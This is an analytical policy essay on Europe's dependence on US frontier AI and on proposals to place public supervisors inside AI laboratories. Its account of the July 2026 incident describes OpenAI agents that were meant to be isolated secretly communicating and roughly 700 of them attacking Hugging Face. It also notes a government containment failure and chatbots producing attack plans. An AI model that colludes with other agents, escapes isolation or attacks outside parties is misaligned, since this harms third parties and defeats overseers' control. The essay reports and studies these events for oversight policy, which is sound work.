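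On 26 June the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign Glasswing partners. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

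US allies had little say. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the British government asked the White House for an exemption and heard there was "zero chance". The EU negotiated with Washington, while politicians in France called for faster support for the French AI company Mistral. On 17 June President Emmanuel Macron led G7 talks on getting access to the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

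The episode fits Baldoni's diagnosis almost exactly, because a political decision in one country interrupted services around the world without notice. By the definition he wrote with Di Luna, Europe lost continuity of access because of a political action, though the models still worked. No public comment by Baldoni on the directive has been found, so this comparison is not his own.

His remedy holds up less well, because the supplier was an American company in the Trusted Tech Alliance and the government that intervened was the ally his plan most depends on. Contestability would not have helped much, because he defines it as a buyer's rights against a supplier. A European customer with full rights to audit Fable 5 and sue Anthropic would still have lost access on 12 June. RUSI cites one partial safeguard, Microsoft's promise to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud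 operations in Europe, but a lawsuit could easily last longer than eighteen days.

Being able to switch models would have been more useful. Customers who had built a service around Fable 5 had an outage, but it was only an inconvenience for those who could move their work to another model. The damage to confidence may last longer. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the software security firm Black Duck said that security leaders had become wary of AI services that can disappear from the global market after a grand launch.

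### How far can Europe rely on an ally?

At the G7 summit, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest American models. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, which also publishes Baldoni, objects that access would become a privilege Washington could grant or remove at will, and that allies would scramble for a place on the list. Baldoni also uses the word "trusted", but for suppliers that buyers judge trustworthy, whereas Lutnick's proposal would have the supplier's government judge the buyers.

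Baldoni's argument includes a reply, that Europe should make itself so useful to the United States that cutting it off would hurt American interests. The events of June give this little support, because the EU already had ASML and a huge market and neither prevented the cutoff, though there is no sign that European governments tried to use them as leverage. Granados Hernández also reports that American lawmakers had introduced a bill to extend US export restrictions on Dutch and Japanese lithography machines. Washington may therefore seek more control over the layer where Europe is strongest.

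He admitted to Politecnico di Milano that democracies are deeply divided, but said that people who favor cooperation must work "beyond political cycles". That is reasonable advice for industrial policy, which takes years to produce results, but it doesn't cover what a government should do if it loses access to a model next month.

RUSI's proposal would fill part of this gap by setting shared, published criteria for what triggers a government review of a model and what qualifies someone as a trusted partner. This would extend something like contestability from companies to the governments that regulate them. An ally could still lose access, but it would know the reasons and could argue against them. However, the United States would have to accept limits on its discretion, and its refusal to exempt Britain suggests that it would not do so readily.

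Others would rather reduce the dependence itself. An Oxford blueprint proposes that middle powers build frontier models jointly. It estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the world's computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. Even if the EU and all the remaining countries pooled their capacity, they would have only 10 percent, less than a seventh of the American share. A joint project could still train a strong model by concentrating its resources, but it would have much less left for serving customers and running experiments.

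Baldoni's objection to splitting the democracies applies here, since he thinks the lost scale would help China and eventually hurt the United States too. He is not wholly opposed to smaller groupings. He called a "CERN for AI", a shared research center modeled on Europe's particle physics laboratory, an interesting prospect, but said Europe's real problems concern the AI industry. He also thinks the most dynamic democracies may form "functional federations", perhaps with Norway or Canada, if Europe's decline accelerates. He treats these federations as a fallback, while supporters of a middle-power model see the June cutoff as a reason to start now.

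In *Le facili sirene della sovranità tecnologica*, a column for Formiche, Stefano da Empoli (2026) draws a more cautious lesson from the same events. He calls the shock understandable but warns that many of the indignant reactions could worsen Europe's problem. He blames Europe's lack of technology champions mainly on its own fragmented market, bureaucracy and weak appetite for innovation. He says comparable companies would take years to emerge even if all these obstacles vanished.

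He supports replacing foreign suppliers in selected sensitive areas, and cites the French secret services' plan to replace the American company Palantir with the French firm ChapsVision. But ChapsVision has revenues of 200 million euros, while Palantir has revenues of 4.5 billion dollars and spends almost 600 million dollars a year on research and development. Da Empoli doubts that Europe can repeat such replacements on a large scale. Smaller firms could get worse products at higher prices, and weaker protection against cyberattacks, because their new suppliers would have less to spend on security.

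This closely resembles Baldoni's case for cost, quality and scale, including the exception for sensitive systems. It also shows that both dependence and ending it too quickly carry security risks. Mythos 5 poses a difficulty for both men because it was a security tool, intended for defenders looking for weaknesses in their own software. Under Baldoni's exception, Europe should have an independent alternative for such work, but it had no comparable model in June 2026. He has not said which security systems should come first, or how Europe should protect them while it builds an alternative.

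## What does he want governments to do about the laboratories that build frontier models?

Baldoni wants independent, publicly accredited supervisors to work inside the laboratories that build frontier models. He also wants governments to employ enough technical staff to understand what those laboratories are doing. He doesn't think legislation is enough, because the companies know far more about their models than the people who write the rules. His plan would narrow that gap, but a European government would find it hard to carry out, since most of the leading laboratories are American.

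### Regulating what nobody fully understands

In his interview with Politecnico di Milano, Baldoni said that regulating what you do not produce is extremely complex, and so is regulating what you do not understand. He thinks Europe has both problems, because its strong industrial system of the 1980s has become a mainly regulatory one and because nobody really knows how these "statistical machines" work. He compared the parts of the EU's AI Act that came after ChatGPT to regulating electricity before understanding Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism.

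He wants governments to regulate or prohibit what people already understand rather than wait. His examples were social scoring (rating people by their behavior), facial recognition, bias in training data, and the watermarking of AI-generated content. A legislature can ban social scoring, for instance, without knowing how a model computes the score. He said that an early version of the act covered these matters and that lawmakers must safeguard them, but that other parts need a thorough rethink.

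The comparison with Maxwell proves less than he suggests. The United States began inspecting steamboat boilers in 1838, before physicists had settled the laws of thermodynamics. Governments can likewise require tests, incident reports and secure storage of model weights without a theory of how a model works. But they need expertise to judge whether a company's tests were any good.

Baldoni gives universities part of the job of overseeing AI. He called them one of the few independent auditors, able to define benchmarks that compare models on ethical and other criteria. He admitted that research has been moving out of universities for years, and that some American companies now run their own postdoctoral programs for people they hire. A university can test a model that a company has released, but it usually can't examine one that is still in training or that only the company's staff use.

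### Supervisors inside the laboratory

In a Newsweek article in September 2026, Baldoni proposed what Michelin (2026) calls embedded oversight. Michelin's *Supervisione pubblica dentro i laboratori*, written for Formiche, paraphrases Baldoni rather than quoting him. Baldoni started from a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to "pace the frontier", which means keeping AI's capabilities from advancing faster than the means of controlling it. Anthropic had promised independent evaluators continuous access to its laboratories, comparable to that of employees. Baldoni thought this could serve as a trial for embedded oversight, which is more ambitious.

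The supervisors would be independent of the company but observe its work from the inside. A public authority would accredit them, and they would be protected from retaliation and subject to conflict-of-interest rules. With employee-level access, they could presumably see unreleased models and internal test results, which outside auditors often can't.

The company would keep operational and legal responsibility for its systems, so the state would not run the models. This should also stop a company from blaming a supervisor who failed to object. But Baldoni would not let companies alone decide how much systemic or catastrophic risk society accepts. He considers that a political decision, and private companies have no democratic mandate to make it.

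According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". The filing informs investors of this risk, but people who own no shares would also bear it.

Baldoni wants continuous supervision because a single check is weak evidence of how a model will behave later. Even if nobody changes its weights, its behavior can vary with its prompts, tools, memory, permissions, surroundings and the other agents it interacts with. For example, an agent that is harmless in a closed test may become dangerous once a customer gives it a browser and a password. Further training also changes a model's behavior, and future systems may improve themselves.

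This is a good argument against certifying a model only once, but it also applies to his plan. Customers choose many of those prompts, tools and permissions after release, and a supervisor inside the laboratory can't watch what they do. Baldoni cites aviation as a field with mature public oversight, and aviation has investigators who examine accidents wherever they happen. AI would need similar investigators in addition to embedded supervisors.

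### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Michelin illustrates the problem with an incident from July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, an AI evaluation group, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

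Michelin tells this story while explaining why the proposal matters, so the emphasis may be the reporter's rather than Baldoni's. Michelin concludes that agents pursuing a goal can combine tools and opportunities in ways their developers did not foresee. But this is a problem for embedded oversight, because OpenAI's own staff already had inside access, and a supervisor working beside them might also have missed the danger.

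The investigation afterward supports Baldoni's position better. According to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the investigators reached some of their major findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data. Supervisors with their own access to the records would have depended less on what the company chose to share, and could have started sooner.

Public bodies can also lose control of agents. LawAI (2026) reported that the British government's AI Security Institute disclosed a serious containment failure in the same period as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A public organization is therefore not necessarily competent to handle these systems, and supervisors who run their own experiments would need strict safeguards too.

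### Expertise in government

In his November interview with Rossi, Baldoni said democratic institutions must acquire their own technical skills rather than rely on outside consultants or the frontier laboratories. He welcomed the choice of Kirsten Davies, a cybersecurity professional, as acting US national cyber director. He expected that countries that combine competence, public trust and speed would prosper, and that those that still think as they did before ChatGPT would fall behind.

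Governments can be tempted to borrow expertise from the companies. In the United States, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency (NSA) to conduct offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. This is nearly the reverse of Baldoni's plan, since the company's people work inside the government. They may be very useful there, but an agency that depends on them will find it harder to confront their employer. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) likewise calls for rebuilding the government's own expertise.

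Better expertise might have helped in June, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards was. A supervisor who already knew the model could have compared it with less capable ones and given both sides an independent opinion. The government might still have ordered the suspension, but it would not have had to rely only on competing accounts from companies.

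### Amodei's proposals

Amodei had been moving toward stronger public controls for months. In a June policy essay, he wrote that transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs were "not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible. On 12 September he asked the whole industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

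Amodei and Baldoni now agree on a good deal, including the need for outsiders in the laboratories. Amodei is more specific about what happens if those outsiders find something alarming, since his plan would let the government stop the training. The supervisors in Michelin's account observe, which prevents harm only if somebody has the power to act on what they see. Baldoni puts more weight on who has the right to decide, which matters because Amodei runs one of the companies his plan would regulate.

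That conflict of interest has drawn criticism. Cerra (2026), in *Il potere di decidere chi rallenta*, compares Amodei's September appeal to a speed limiter, which manufacturers fit only to fast cars, so it also certifies the car's power. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

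David Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser, has attacked Amodei's plans from the opposite side, as needless bureaucracy. Amodei replied to such critics in August that the effect of regulation "really depends" on what it consists of, and that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Baldoni's plan can also fairly be judged by which companies it would slow down. Large laboratories could easily afford to host supervisors, so a rule that covered every AI developer would hurt small firms most. Limiting it to frontier models would avoid much of that harm.

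Baldoni's plan also begins with a promise that Anthropic made voluntarily and could withdraw. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, argues for oversight that does not need the industry's permission. Embedded supervision would meet that standard only if the law required it.

### Independent auditors as an alternative

Some critics of self-regulation also oppose creating a government agency. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator under White House control. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would license private verification organizations outside the laboratories. These organizations would evaluate whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds,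 according to a commentary supporting the bill (Fortune, 2026).

Outside auditors are more independent because they don't share an office with the people they judge, and a published standard gives them a firmer basis than personal opinion. But an auditor who visits occasionally could miss the changes that worry Baldoni. His argument also implies that a public authority answerable to voters should set the "acceptable bounds". If companies can choose and pay their own verifiers, the verifiers will have a reason to be lenient.

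Specialists in frontier AI auditing have proposed something between the two. They want audits to cover the whole organization, including its information security, its safety decisions and the models it uses internally, with graded levels of assurance that make clear what each audit can and can't establish. Audits at the deeper levels would presumably need much of the access Baldoni wants for his supervisors. The two approaches could be combined, with an independent body writing the standards and embedded supervisors checking daily whether the company meets them.

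### Capture, staff and secrecy

Supervisors who spend years inside a company may come to think like its employees or hope to join them. Kornbluh writes that Anthropic's stock market listing made hundreds of its staff worth more than $100 million each. No government salary can compete with that, so an important safeguard would be to bar supervisors from joining the company for some years after they leave the post. Even then, working on site would not guarantee effective supervision. American regulators had examiners stationed inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, but this did not prevent it.

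Politicians can capture supervisors too. The US government's AI testing center is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Public accreditation would not protect a supervisor from that kind of pressure, but reporting to a legislature might help. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, recently had investigators pose as attackers to test four leading chatbots. Kornbluh reports that each produced workable plans for serious attacks in less than 12 hours.

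Finding enough supervisors would be difficult. According to Brookings' *Researchers united*, an AI technologist once estimated that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. A supervisor needs to notice what a frontier model's builders have overlooked, even without being able to build one.

AI can't yet fill the gap reliably. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to help review about 1,300 very long transcripts. *Agent Risks and Oversight* reports that these agents repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and expressed too much confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol is also an OpenAI model, so the investigators were relying partly on a product of the company under investigation.

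Secrecy is harder to settle, because supervisors would learn things that competitors and hostile states want to know, while the public needs some way to judge the supervisors. The US government already reviews models before release under a voluntary scheme with unpublished rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies were told to submit models nearly ready for launch. That is too late to influence most of their development. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has joined OpenAI, fears that intelligence agencies will test models the public has never heard of against standards nobody can disclose, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Embedded supervisors could reduce that danger by publishing their standards and general conclusions while keeping technical details confidential.

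### Supervising American laboratories from Europe

An Italian supervisor inside Anthropic would have lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, as the company's foreign staff did, even with accreditation from Italy or the EU. Baldoni's plan therefore needs the consent of the US government as well as the company, and that consent would have to hold even during a dispute between allies.

Outside evaluators can run some checks remotely. In an evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) sent encrypted questions into a secure computing environment that also held the encrypted model. Google did not see the questions, and AVERI did not see the model's weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context, according to *Frontier AI Oversight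 and Governance* (2026). European authorities could use the same method to test models in their own languages without placing anyone in California. They would learn how a model answers, but very little about how the laboratory trains its models, guards them or uses them internally.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, appoint independent experts to do it, and request access to a model, including its source code. This falls short of a permanent place inside a laboratory, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The rules on general-purpose models are the main part of the act that lawmakers added after ChatGPT. If Europe reconsiders those additions as thoroughly as Baldoni wants, it should keep this power, because the supervisors he proposes would need it.
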